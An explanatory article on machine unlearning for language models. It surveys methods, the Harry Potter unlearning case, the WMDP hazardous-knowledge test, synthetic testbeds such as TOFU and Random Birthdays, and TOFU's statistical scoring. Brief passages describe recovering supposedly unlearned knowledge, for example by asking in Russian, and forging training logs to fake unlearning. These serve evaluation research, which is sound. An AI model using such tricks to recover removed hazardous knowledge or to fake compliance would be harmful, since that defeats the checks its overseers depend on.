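# Synthetic-data testbeds for machine unlearning

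## What unlearning is and why it is hard to check

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen facts, skills or the influence of chosen training data. The idea grew out of privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand the erasure of their personal data, and a model may have memorized the records it was trained on. Much of the early work dealt with image classifiers. The main subject today is large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next token (a word or part of one). Individuals want their personal details removed from these models, publishers want their texts removed, and safety researchers want to remove knowledge that would help someone build a weapon.

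Retraining the model without the data would remove the data's influence, but this is too expensive for a large model, so researchers look for quick ways to change the trained model instead. It is hard to tell whether such a change has worked. A model that fails a question about a removed fact may still hold the fact in a form that the question did not bring out, and one that answers correctly may have guessed or learned the fact from other text. Researchers therefore build testbeds, in which they design the dataset, the models trained on it and the measurements together so that they know the right outcome in advance.

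### Exact and approximate unlearning

The forget set is the data or facts that a method must remove, and the retain set is what it must preserve. The original model has learned both. The retrained model, which went through the same training without the forget set, is the standard for comparison. Ideally, nobody could tell the unlearned model from the retrained one. Terms vary between papers. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) calls the original model the "reference model", while *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), a testbed of invented authors, uses the same phrase for a model trained only on the retain set.

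Training involves chance, for instance in the starting weights and the order of the data, so retraining can produce many different models. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines exact unlearning as producing the same probability distribution over models as retraining does. Matching a retrained model's answers on a finite list of questions is a much weaker condition. Retraining is the simplest exact method, but others need less computation. *Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) describes SISA training, which splits the data into shards, trains a separate sub-model on each and combines the results. When someone asks for data to be deleted, the developer retrains only the sub-models whose shards contained it. The developer has to set this up before training, so it doesn't help with a model that already exists.

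Approximate unlearning relaxes this requirement. The usual formal version uses two small numbers, ε and δ. The probability that unlearning produces a model in any given set may be at most e^ε times the probability for retraining, plus δ, and the same bound must hold with unlearning and retraining swapped. When ε and δ are both zero, this is exact unlearning. *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024) notes that provable methods exist for convex models, a simple class without misleading local optima, and for some cases with altered training or idealized conditions. Most current work offers no proof and runs tests instead. For language models, "approximate" usually means that unlearning is supported only by such tests.

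### Removing data and removing a capability

People ask for unlearning with two different aims, and one and the same result can satisfy one of them and fail the other.

Privacy and copyright requests concern particular data. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) give the example, in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, of a newspaper that wants one investigative article on corporate environmental violations removed. The model should lose the names of whistleblowers that only this article printed, and keep what it learned about environmental regulation elsewhere. If it can still answer a question about the article because other sources support the answer, unlearning has not failed. Too much forgetting can also be a fault. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *MUSE*, a benchmark built on news articles and the Harry Potter books, that a model which assigns a text an abnormally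 low probability reveals that the text was once in its training data.

Safety requests concern a capability, whatever its source. The common test is WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry from Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*. A model that works out a dangerous procedure from harmless textbooks has failed, even if a retrained model would do the same. The forget set also represents a topic rather than specific training data to remove. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) uses papers and documents on the hazardous topics as the forget set and Wikitext, a general text collection, as the retain set. It applies its method to models pretrained by others, which may not have been trained on those documents. As Xu and colleagues observe, a fact or capability may derive from records that nobody can identify. Without those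 records, nobody can tell which documents to leave out when retraining. A testbed that scores methods by their closeness to a retrained model therefore measures the removal of data, and a good score is weak evidence that a method removes dangerous skills.

### The methods in brief

Most methods briefly continue the model's training with a new objective. In the table, L(F) and L(R) are the model's average loss on the forget set and the retain set; the loss is low when the model gives the true text a high probability. Maini and colleagues used gradient ascent, gradient difference, KL minimization and "I don't know" training as baselines. Zhang and colleagues introduced negative preference optimization (NPO), and Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) turned it into SimNPO in *Simplicity Prevails*. Li and colleagues introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU).

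| Method | What training minimizes | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | −L(F) | Make the forget set less probable |
| Gradient difference | −L(F) + L(R) | The same, while still training on the retain set |
| KL minimization | −L(F) + KL(original ‖ current) on R | The same as gradient ascent, while keeping predictions on the retain set near those of the original model |
| "I don't know" training | L(R) + L(F with new answers) | Teach refusals such as "I do not know the answer" for forget-set questions |
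| NPO | (2/β) · average of log(1 + (p/p₀)^β) on F | Push the probability p of a forget-set answer below its value p₀ in the original model |
| SimNPO | (2/β) · average of log(1 + p^(β/n)) on F | Push p down without reference to p₀, allowing for the answer's length n |
| RMU | Squared distance of h(F) from c·u, plus α times the squared distance of h(R) from h₀(R) | Scramble the internal activations h on the forget set and keep them unchanged on the retain set |

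The KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The experimenter sets β, c and α. Experimenters often add a retain-set term to NPO and SimNPO.

The loss in gradient ascent has no upper limit, so training has no natural stopping point. Zhang and colleagues found that the model's general usefulness soon drops to zero and its output turns to gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse. In NPO, the push on an example fades once p is far below p₀, and by their analysis the model moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly. As β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent. Fan and colleagues argue that distance from the original model is the wrong measure, because NPO further suppresses answers that were only weakly learned while doing too little to strongly memorized ones. SimNPO therefore drops the comparison with the original model.

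One term of RMU's loss pushes the model's internal activations on forget-set tokens towards a random vector c·u, which *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes as fixed in advance. A second term keeps the retain-set activations close to those of a frozen copy of the model. Neither term depends on what a retrained model would do, so RMU suits removing a capability better than meeting a privacy request.

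### Why real text makes a poor test: the Harry Potter case

In 2023, two Microsoft researchers tried to make the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 forget the Harry Potter books. Their unlearning took about one GPU-hour (an hour of work by one graphics processor), compared with the more than 184,000 that *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023) reports for pretraining the model.

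They avoided gradient ascent because, where Harry introduces himself with the words "my name is", penalizing the prediction "Harry" mainly damages the model's handling of "my name is". They wanted the word that a model without the books would have predicted, and since they had no such model, they estimated its predictions. They trained a copy of the model further on the books and treated tokens whose scores rose as specific to the books. They also had GPT-4 list about 1,500 names and expressions with neutral substitutes ("Mystic Academy" for "Hogwarts"), and used the original model to predict the next words of the substituted text. They combined the two results to get new target words for the original text, then trained the model on those targets.

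The unlearning appeared to work well. The changed model completed "Harry Potter's two best friends are" with "a talking cat and a dragon". Its familiarity score, based on 300 prompts, fell from 0.290 to 0.007, while its score on HellaSwag, a common-sense benchmark, fell only from 0.577 to 0.557.

It was hard to tell what the model had lost, because Eldan and Russinovich had no access to Llama 2's training data and could not know how often the books appeared in it or what other text about them it contained. The model still leaked some knowledge, such as naming Hogwarts when asked for famous fictional schools. They judged that every leak was at the level of a Wikipedia article and suspected sources outside the books. That is plausible, but nobody can check it, because encyclopedias, reviews and fan sites repeat the same facts. The model could also be right by chance. GPT-4 sorted its completions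 into categories, and those put down to accidental familiarity or a "lucky guess" did not count towards the score. This relied on GPT-4's judgment of what was luck, where a measured rate of lucky guesses would be better. The two researchers found GPT-4 inaccurate enough at the task that they inspected the final model's completions by hand.

Other researchers soon extracted more Harry Potter content from the model. *The Boy Who Survived* (2024) reports getting repeated mentions of Harry Potter in fewer than a dozen trials. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) shows that the model answered "Who is Harry Potter?" correctly in Russian, referring to J. K. Rowling's novels, although in English it had answered "a British actor, writer, and director". Unlearning had therefore not removed the topic. For a copyright request, though, the Russian answer is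 arguably the better one, because a model trained on the rest of the internet but not the books would surely still identify Harry Potter correctly. Only a model retrained without the books could show how much information about him should remain.

In the books half of MUSE, Lee and colleagues made the novels the forget set and a fan wiki the retain set, and used a model retrained without the novels for comparison. The test scores a model's answers to questions about the novels from 0 to 100 by their word overlap with the true answers. Fan and colleagues report that the original model scored 58.32 and the retrained model still scored 28.90. About half the original score therefore did not depend on training on the novels, and could have come from the wiki, earlier training or wording that any sensible answer shares. Gradient ascent and SimNPO both reached 0.00, which would look like perfect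 unlearning without the retrained model's score for comparison.

Ghosal and colleagues found the same effect in a billion-parameter model trained on Wikipedia's roughly six million articles. A model retrained without a particular article could still answer questions about some facts that seemed to appear only there, apparently because related articles contained enough information to infer them, so they call these "inferred facts". Maini and colleagues conclude that famous subjects are the wrong target for unlearning, because it is unclear what forgetting a former president would mean and the people likely to ask for removal are those mentioned in only a few documents.

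### Why the weights cannot decide

Because behaviour is so ambiguous, one alternative is to check the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Several early methods defined approximate unlearning as producing weights close to those of a retrained model. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) showed that this definition leads to a contradiction.

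Their argument starts from how training works. Each step takes a small batch of examples, computes a weight change for each one, and moves the weights by the average. Different batches can have the same or nearly the same average. Suppose a model's owner has logged every step and someone asks for one example to be removed. The owner can replace each logged batch that contained the example with a batch from the remaining data that would have moved the weights by the same amount, within a small tolerance. Thudi and colleagues call this forging. The altered log is a valid record of training without the example, and it ends at the weights the model already has, so by the definition the model has unlearned the example without any change to its weights.

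Different training examples can have nearly the same effect on a model, which Thudi and colleagues compare to borrowed bricks in a Lego castle. When one friend wants a brick back, the builder can hand over an identical brick from another friend and leave the castle standing. Thudi and colleagues made such replacements on standard models and datasets, and concluded that unlearning is a property of the procedure that produced a model and that no test of the weights can establish it. Even a full training log does not prove to an outsider that the owner retrained.

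Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning*, found further problems with judging unlearning by how close a model is to the retrained one. They proved that two simple linear networks can be arbitrarily close in weights and test error but differ sharply in fairness and in resistance to manipulated inputs. Conversely, a network with random weights contains nothing from the forget set but is far from the retrained model.

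Forging is a concern when an auditor has to check the claims of an owner who may be dishonest. It is less of a concern in a testbed, where the researcher trains both models, knows which one was trained on the forget set, and can compare what they do. Forging also requires substitutes for the forgotten data. An ordinary photograph in a large collection has plenty, but an invented fact that resembles nothing else in the data presumably has few.

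### Four things a testbed can make exact

A testbed can control where a model learns a fact. If the experimenter invented the fact, the model cannot have learned it from an encyclopedia or fan site, and the experimenter knows every training text that states it.

A synthetic-data testbed can supply the model that never saw the fact. If the model is small, or the facts are added to a finished model in a short extra round of training, it is practical to repeat the training without the forget set. Researchers then don't have to estimate that model's answers the way Eldan and Russinovich did.

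Synthetic data can let the experimenter set the guess rate, which is the score of a model that never saw the facts. If each answer is drawn at random from ten equally likely options, such a model will answer correctly about 10 percent of the time, so a score of 10 percent after unlearning is not evidence that the model still knows the facts.

With a synthetic testbed, researchers can also train the model so that a given fact is stored in weights chosen beforehand. They can then check whether an unlearning method changed those weights or only blocked access to them.

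No testbed is "exact" in all four senses at once. Inventing a fact does not reveal which weights store it, and making the model store it in chosen weights takes an unusual kind of training, so the results may not carry over to ordinary models. The Wikipedia model of Ghosal and colleagues comes closer than most. It assigns each article its own set of 100 neurons from a pool of 8,000, and a retrained model is available for comparison. But the text is real, so the experimenters relied on an automatic search for near-duplicates to judge whether a fact had only one source. The inferred facts also have no guess rate set in advance, and the experimenters could identify them only by testing the retrained model.

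## Inventing facts that a model cannot know or guess

A model can still guess an invented fact. This is harder to prevent than it seems, because researchers usually have another language model write the invented text, and language models tend to repeat the same patterns. TOFU reports that its first draft had this problem.

### TOFU's 200 authors

For TOFU, Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each, for a total of 4,000 pairs. Every question contains the author's full name, so it is clear whom it concerns. The experimenter gives a finished model a short extra round of training (fine-tuning) on the pairs, with five passes through the data. An unlearning method then has to remove 2, 10 or 20 of the authors (1, 5 or 10 percent of the data) and keep the others. It has to remove everything about each of those authors, so TOFU does not cover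 requests to delete one fact about a person and keep the rest.

The first draft had 50 fictitious authors, whose details GPT-4 invented from a general prompt. Most were born between 1970 and 1980, with a very high concentration in 1975, and August was the most common birth month. Most book titles contained words like "echoes", "shadows", "tides" and "whispers", and none of the authors wrote self-help books. Most had similar upbringings, a university education and a "magical" writing style.

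Suppose GPT-4 invented a set of authors and gave three in ten of them the birth year 1975. A model trained on some of these authors could learn to answer "1975" for everyone, and it would be correct for about 30 percent of the authors it had not been trained on. An experimenter who saw that score after unlearning might conclude that the method had failed. A model trained on none of the authors might make the same guess, because GPT-4 presumably learned to favor that year from the kind of text that other language models are also trained on.

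Maini and colleagues therefore fixed the main attributes before GPT-4 wrote anything. The final prompt gives each author's birthplace, gender, birth year, genre and parents' occupations. It also supplies title keywords from two real books in the genre, taken from a public list of books on Goodreads. The word counts became much more even, and on inspection the authors looked far more varied.

Some clues remain because TOFU prompts GPT-4 to choose a name that suits the author's birthplace, gender and birth year, and titles that fit the genre. A model that has never heard of Carmen Montenegro, one of the 200 invented authors, could reasonably guess that she is a woman from a Spanish-speaking country. Nobody can calculate how often such guesses will succeed, so TOFU's guess rate has to be measured.

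*FAME* (Savelli, La Quatra and colleagues, 2025), a later testbed of 1,000 fictional actors in five languages, shows how much fixed attributes help. The researchers compared 50 actors per language that a model invented freely with 50 whose details they had drawn beforehand from lists and random generators. When the model chose the names, the number of distinct names was 42 to 82 percent of the number of actors, depending on the language. When a generator chose them, all the names were distinct. The share of distinct hobbies and interests rose from 31–58 percent to 85–91 percent. Birthplaces improved less, and in English they became less varied, because the researchers allowed only British towns, while the model had chosen places from across the English-speaking world.

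### What a score of 0.36 means

The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 already scored 0.36 on TOFU's questions before fine-tuning, and it scored 0.98 afterwards. The score is ROUGE-L recall, which is the length of the longest series of words that the model's answer and the true answer share in the same order, divided by the length of the true answer.

Llama 2 very likely earned most of its 36 percent score by repeating words from the question and using ordinary phrasing, so the score overstates how many of the facts it knew. For example, TOFU's answer about genre is that Carmen Montenegro "predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction". A model that gave the same sentence but replaced "Historical Fiction" with "Romance" would match eight of the ten words and score 0.8 despite naming the wrong genre.

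The starting score also varies between models. Phi-1.5, a smaller model from Microsoft, went from 0.44 to 0.87. A score of 0.40 after unlearning is slightly above Llama 2's starting score and slightly below Phi-1.5's, so it means little without the starting score for the model being tested. The truth ratio, which compares the probabilities of similarly worded wrong and right answers, gives less credit for phrasing alone.

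The untrained model is also an imperfect baseline, because it has not learned how TOFU's answers usually sound. Savelli and colleagues measured the guess rate better by using a retrained model and by keeping some actors out of all training. Their score counts shared sequences of words on a scale from 0 to 100. On the forget set, the original billion-parameter model scored 79.5 and the retrained model scored 29.2. On the actors that neither model had seen, the original model scored 29.0 and the retrained model 28.6. The close agreement suggests that about 29 points come from style and guessing. For example, when asked when Monica Hughes was born, the retrained model replied with a full sentence in the right form but gave a date in the wrong year.

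### Random Birthdays

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, built a much simpler dataset by generating random names and giving each one a random birth year. A typical entry states that Aidan Li was born in 1965. Unlike in TOFU, a model cannot infer the answer from the person's name, or from anyone else's birth year.

They checked this independence. The dataset has five parts, each with 157 test questions. They took a model that had never seen any of the birthdays, trained it on some of the parts and tested it on another. The best accuracy they could get was 31.2 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing among the four years that each question offers.

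The six-point gap is probably mostly luck, not a leak. On 157 questions, 31.2 percent is 49 correct answers, against 39 expected by chance, and the standard error of a single test is about 3.5 points. The figure is also the best of many noisy scores, which will usually be above their average. Deeb and Roger's standard procedure tries six learning rates (the size of each training step) and records the accuracy after each of six passes. A small leak is still possible. For example, if the wrong years tended to fall on both sides of the right one, a model could learn to avoid the extremes.

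Even in a dataset this simple, a handful of faulty entries reversed a main finding about the unlearning methods. In the first version, a few names appeared twice with different birthdays. Deeb and Roger could bring back the birthdays after unlearning by retraining the model on some of them, so the methods seemed only to have hidden the information. After a reviewer asked about duplicate names, Deeb and Roger replaced the duplicates and could no longer recover most of the birthdays after two of the three methods.

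### Multiple-choice options that give the answer away

Random numbers make dull text, so researchers who want realistic documents need another way to control guessing, such as filtering the questions. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o invent events and write news articles, blog posts, encyclopedia entries and other documents about them. The same model answered each question about the documents twice, once with the relevant document and once without it. For their multiple-choice tests, they kept only questions that the model could not answer without the document.

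The filter did not work as well as they had hoped. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on documents about two-thirds of the events and tested it on four-option questions. Accuracy rose from 31.9 to 45.3 percent on the events in its training data, and almost as much, from 30.5 to 43.4 percent, on events it had never read about. Most of the improvement therefore did not come from learning the facts.

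Weak wrong options explain part of this. Kirchenbauer and colleagues added the options after filtering the questions, and many were easy to rule out. One question asks who discovered the "Waterfall Whisper" phenomenon, but only one option, "Thomas Bright", is a person. The others are "tie", "Western and Eastern" and "acoustic engineering and psychological principles". "Western and Eastern" was an option for almost a third of the questions, so a model could gain points by learning to stop choosing it. Even when they excluded the cases where the model had stopped choosing this option, it learned 21 percent of the questions it had first got wrong about familiar events and 19 percent of those about unfamiliar events. They also suspect that the documents for different events are too similar.

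The guess rate in an unlearning test can therefore change during training. An unlearned model that scored 43 percent would be doing no better than the trained model does on events it has never encountered, but it would seem to remember a good deal if the experimenter had measured the guess rate before training, at 30.5 percent. It is safer to measure the guess rate after training, on unseen facts of the same kind.

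### Why one wording is not enough

If a model could never answer questions about a fact, the test is also uninformative, because failing to answer after unlearning isn't evidence that unlearning worked. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) showed how easily this happens, using biographies of 100,000 invented people.

Each biography has six sentences, which give the birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. Allen-Zhu and Li drew the first five attributes independently and at random, and chose each sentence from about 50 templates. They trained a small model from scratch on everyone's biographies, then taught it to answer questions about half of the people and tested it on the other half. When each person had a single biography with the sentences in a fixed order, the model could reproduce the biographies almost perfectly but answered only 9.7 percent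 of the questions correctly. Its accuracy rose to 96.6 percent with five biographies per person, worded differently and with the sentences shuffled.

Both kinds of variation mattered. Five wordings in the same order gave 41 percent, and one wording in five different orders gave 70 percent.

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to read the attributes from the model's internal activations at different points in a biography. With one biography per person, the classifier predicted the employer only about 2 percent of the time until just before the employer's name appeared, when its accuracy jumped to nearly 100 percent. Always naming the most common employer would have been right 1.5 percent of the time. The model had apparently learned to name the company as the continuation of a text containing a particular birthday, city and university, but a question gives it only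 the person's name. With five shuffled biographies per person, the classifier could read all six attributes almost perfectly before any of them had appeared in the text, so the model had linked them to the name.

Training on questions from the start also helps. When Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model on the biographies mixed with questions about half of the people, it answered 86.6 percent of the questions about the other half, even with only one biography per person. TOFU's models learn from questions and answers directly, so they can answer the questions before unlearning, but each question has only one wording. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Domains to Instances* that this lets a method suppress the wording and leave the fact in place, so that a small change to the question brings the answer back. They propose having the model itself rephrase each statement in the forget set.

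The biographies also show that a guess rate can be wrong if it ignores dependence between facts. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) adapts the dataset partly because no fact in it follows from the others. Allen-Zhu and Li's version has one exception, because the place of work is always the city where the employer has its headquarters. A model that has forgotten where someone worked can still infer the city from the employer.

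The scoring rule can also make answers easier to guess. There are 300 equally likely universities, so the chance of guessing the full name is one in 300. But Allen-Zhu and Li sometimes score only the first token of an answer, and a model that always guesses the most common first token is right 37 percent of the time, presumably because so many names begin with "University".

### Realistic personal records

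*PANORAMA* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2025) is closer to the traces that people leave online. It contains 384,789 texts, about 40 per person, which OpenAI's o3-mini wrote from 9,674 generated profiles of people in eight English-speaking countries. The texts include encyclopedia-style articles, social media posts, forum posts, reviews, comments and classified ads. A phone number may appear in an ad for a used sofa, and a spouse's name in a restaurant review. The texts provide the variety of wording that the biographies needed, without templates.

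Selvam and Ghosh wanted believable people, so they made age limit education, education influence the job, and the job influence salary and wealth. A model that has forgotten a surgeon's salary can therefore still make a good estimate, and how often such guesses would be right is unknown. The ground truth is also imperfect, because o3-mini occasionally made up social media handles that were not in the profile.

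Selvam and Ghosh tested memorization by giving a 7-billion-parameter model the start of a text and counting how often it continued nearly correctly. The rate rose from 8.8 percent after one exposure to each text to 51.2 percent after 25. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model can have this skill without being able to answer questions, and PANORAMA has no questions. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) added questions when they used the profiles to test unlearning, and concentrated on four details that vary in how easy they are to predict. An email address can often be guessed from a name, while a driver's license number is practically impossible to guess.

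### A worked example

Suppose a researcher wants to train a model on 1,000 invented people, each with a home town, a job, an employer and a hobby, and then use an unlearning method to make the model forget 100 of them, a total of 400 facts.

The researcher first decides how many values each attribute can take. With k equally likely values, the guess rate is 1/k, and a fact carries log₂ k bits of information. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 400 to expect from guessing alone, and the number to expect if the model still retained 20 of the facts.

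| Possible answers | Guess rate | Bits per fact | Correct by luck (usual range) | Correct if 20 facts remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 2 | 100 (83 to 117) | 115 |
| 64 | 1.6% | 6 | 6 (2 to 11) | 26 |
| 1,024 | 0.1% | 10 | 0.4 (0 to 2) | 20 |

The 20 surviving facts are indistinguishable from noise with four options but stand out clearly with 64. A list of 1,024 would do slightly better, but most values would belong to only about one person, so a method could pass by making the model stop mentioning that value altogether. With 64, about 14 of the 900 people the model must remember share each home town, so the method has to break the link between a person and a town while keeping the town.

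The researcher can also correct a score for guessing. If s is the score and g is the guess rate, the model knows roughly (s − g)/(1 − g) of the facts. A score of 26 out of 400, or 6.5 percent, becomes 5 percent after correction, or 20 facts. The formula assumes that the model guesses at random whenever it doesn't know the answer.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimated that a model can store about two bits per parameter if it is trained on each fact 1,000 times, and about one bit if it is trained on each fact 100 times. The 4,000 facts here contain 24,000 bits, not counting the names. At 100 exposures, even a small model with 124 million parameters can store about 5,000 times that amount. Allen-Zhu and Li found that capacity at 100 exposures fell by a factor of 20 when useless text made up seven-eighths of the training data, but that would still be more than enough.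 So if the model fails to learn the facts, the reason is not a lack of capacity.

A hundred exposures could come from 20 wordings of each fact and five passes through the data, with five more wordings held back for the test. These numbers suit a model trained from scratch, whereas TOFU's five passes were enough for a large pretrained model. Forget and retain facts should have the same number of exposures, since repetition may also affect how hard a fact is to remove.

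The retain facts need the same form as the forget facts, and the simplest way to ensure this is to choose the 100 people at random from the 1,000. In their main tests on Random Birthdays, Deeb and Roger used general exam questions as the retain set, so a method could do well by making the model bad at all birthdays. In a separate experiment, they used other random birthdays, so the method had to distinguish between people.

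Finally, the researcher invents another 100 people and leaves them out of training. The score on their 400 facts should be close to 1.6 percent. If it is much higher, the model can infer the answers from something in the data. A name can be a clue to the home town or job, so a random generator should choose names without regard to either. Ordinary words also have associations, which *Behemoth* (2026) avoids by using fully artificial text with its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

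| Confound | Choice that removes or reduces it |
|---|---|
| The model learned the fact from other text | Invent the fact |
| The model that writes the text favours certain values | Draw the values at random before it writes |
| One fact about a person predicts another | Draw each attribute independently |
| The name hints at the answer | Draw names independently of the attributes |
| Two people have the same name | Check for duplicates |
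| Some multiple-choice options are obviously wrong | Draw all options from the same list, or ask open questions |
| Familiar phrasing earns points | Score only the value itself, in full |
| The model learns the general style of the answers | Measure the guess rate after training, on people left out of it |
| The model can recite a text but cannot answer questions about it | Train on several wordings and orders, and test before unlearning |
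| The method suppresses only one wording | Test with wordings that neither training nor unlearning used |
| The method damages every fact of the same kind | Choose forget and retain facts at random from one pool |
| The model saw some facts more often than others | Give all facts the same number of exposures |

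## Comparing with a model that never saw the facts

Researchers can estimate how often a model guesses correctly on average by asking it about people left out of its training data. A model retrained without the forget set allows a closer comparison, because researchers can ask it and the unlearned model the same forget-set questions and check whether their answers are similar. Maini and colleagues based TOFU's main score, forget quality, on this comparison.

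### Forget quality, step by step

The calculation starts with a single question, such as the one about Carmen Montenegro's genre. GPT-4 reworded the right answer ("Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Historical Fiction") and wrote five wrong answers in the same form, including one with "Romance" as the genre. The experimenter then reads off the probability that the model being tested gives to each sentence, without having it write anything.

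Long sentences are less probable than short ones because they contain more tokens. The experimenter therefore raises the probability of an answer with k tokens to the power 1/k, which gives a typical probability per token. A four-token answer with a probability of 0.0081, for example, gets 0.3. The truth ratio is then:

truth ratio = average adjusted probability of the wrong answers ÷ adjusted probability of the reworded right answer

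If the wrong answers have an average probability of 0.15 and the right one has 0.60, the ratio of wrong to right is 0.25, and the model clearly gives the right answer more probability. With 0.27 and 0.30, the ratio is 0.9, and the model barely separates them. The right answer is reworded because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact sentence in the training data.

A single truth ratio can't show that a model has forgotten, because even a model never trained on facts about the author will give some wrong answers a higher probability than the right one and others a lower probability. TOFU therefore compares the unlearned model's ratios for all the forget-set questions with the retrained model's. For any value x, the experimenter finds the share of each model's ratios that are at most x. If 70 percent of the unlearned model's ratios are at most 0.8, but only 50 percent of the retrained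 model's are, the gap at 0.8 is 0.2. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test uses the largest such gap, called D.

The test converts D into a p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. When each model answers n questions, the formula that Maini and colleagues give simplifies to:

p ≈ 2 · e^(−n·D²)

The approximation fails for very small gaps, which need an exact calculation. This p-value is the forget quality. If it is below 0.05, the usual threshold, the test distinguishes the two models and unlearning has failed. Before any unlearning, Maini and colleagues compared the original Llama 2 model with one retrained without 10 percent of the authors and got 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁹, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.33 by the formula.

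TOFU uses the truth ratio instead of the plain probability of the right answer because two retrained models that differ only in their random seed (the number that fixes the chance events in training) can give the same answer different probabilities. It rejects tests that compare averages, such as the t-test, because two distributions can have the same average but different shapes.

### Model utility

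A model that produces gibberish can still have a high forget quality. It may give similar, very low probabilities to right and wrong answers, so its truth ratios can look like those of a model that never learned the facts. TOFU therefore also reports model utility, which measures performance on everything outside the forget set.

Model utility is the harmonic mean of nine results, from three measurements on each of three sets of questions. The sets cover the invented authors in the retain set, real authors, and general facts about the world. The measurements are the probability of the right answer, the word overlap between the model's own answer and the true one (ROUGE-L recall), and the truth ratio. The truth ratio is subtracted from 1 so that higher is better, and negative values are set to zero. The harmonic mean is nine divided by the sum of the results' reciprocals, and one low result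 lowers it far more than it lowers the ordinary average. If eight results are 0.9 and the ninth is 0.05, the ordinary average is 0.81 but the harmonic mean is 0.31.

Model utility can also rise without the model's answers getting better. In *Temper-Then-Tilt*, Block, Mohri and colleagues (2026) tested unlearning methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model whose utility was 0.637 before unlearning. One method, UnDIAL, raised utility to 0.697 by making the model more confident in the right answers, although the word overlap of its answers fell slightly, from 0.948 to 0.927. Block and colleagues prefer to use only the harmonic mean of the three word-overlap scores. Their argument is sound, but the change also helps their own method, which deliberately flattens the model's probabilities and so scores badly on the part of model utility that measures those probabilities.

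### The same gap can pass or fail

The number of questions appears in the formula for p, so forget quality depends on the size of the forget set as well as on how well a method works.

| Split | Authors to forget | Questions | Forget quality if the gap is 0.2 | Largest gap that passes at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 5% | 10 | 200 | 0.0007 | 0.14 |
| 10% | 20 | 400 | 0.0000002 | 0.10 |

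A gap of 0.2 passes easily with 40 questions but fails by a factor of more than 200,000 with 400. Scores from different splits are therefore not comparable, although researchers do compare them. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) tested ICUL, which adds misleading examples to the prompt without changing the weights. Its forget quality was 0.405 at the 1 percent split, 0.088 at 5 percent and 0.006 at 10 percent, and they conclude that the method gets worse as it has more to forget. But under the formula, these scores correspond to gaps of 0.20, 0.125 and 0.12. The score fell because the number of questions grew, not because the model moved further from the retrained one.

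The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, but TOFU's are not. It has 20 questions about each author, and a model that has kept some memory of an author will probably do better on many of them. Survey statisticians correct for this kind of clustering by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)·r, where m is the size of a cluster and r is the correlation within it. With a correlation of only 0.1, TOFU's 400 questions carry about as much information as 138 independent ones, and the p-value for a gap of 0.2 rises from 0.0000002 to 0.008. At the 1 percent split, the 40 questions cover only two authors, so a method may succeed or fail because of something peculiar to one of them.

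A second dependence works in the opposite direction, because both models answer the same questions. A question whose wrong answers sound plausible raises the truth ratio of both models, which keeps the two distributions closer together than separate samples would be. When Maini and colleagues compared three retrained models with one another, all six p-values were between 0.77 and 0.99, whereas equivalent models and independent samples should give p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Forget quality is therefore better treated as a score for closeness than as a real probability.

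### From failure in 2024 to near-perfect scores

The first results, from Maini and colleagues in 2024, were poor. They tried gradient ascent, gradient difference, KL minimization and "I don't know" training on Llama 2 and the smaller Phi-1.5. At the 1 percent split, no method raised Phi-1.5's score above 0.001 or Llama 2's above 0.01. With 40 questions, a score of 0.01 means a gap of 0.36, so the unlearned models were still very different from the retrained ones. Doubling the training to ten passes did not raise Phi-1.5's score above 0.05.

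On the larger splits, some runs reached a high forget quality, but only by ruining the model. After two passes of KL minimization, for example, Llama 2 responded to a question about an invented author's plans by starting a sentence and then repeating the word "running". The damage was worst for knowledge similar to the forget set. As gradient difference removed 5 percent of the authors from Llama 2, word overlap dropped sharply on the remaining invented authors, less on real authors and hardly at all on world facts.

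Within months, *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reported a forget quality of 0.99 at the 1 percent split. TOFU is still in use, and *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) reports forget quality and model utility on it. The table compares recent results at the two larger splits. Its last column comes from *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026).

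| Method | Split | Gupta and colleagues, Llama 3.2 3B | Block and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B, mean of five trials | Lizzo and Heck, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 5% | 0.965 | 0.793 | – |
| NPO | 10% | 0.942 | 0.185 | 0.029 |
| SimNPO | 5% | 0.924 | 0.745 | – |
| SimNPO | 10% | 0.984 | 0.536 | – |
| RMU | 5% | 0.466 | 0.532 | – |
| RMU | 10% | 0.581 | 0.001 | – |

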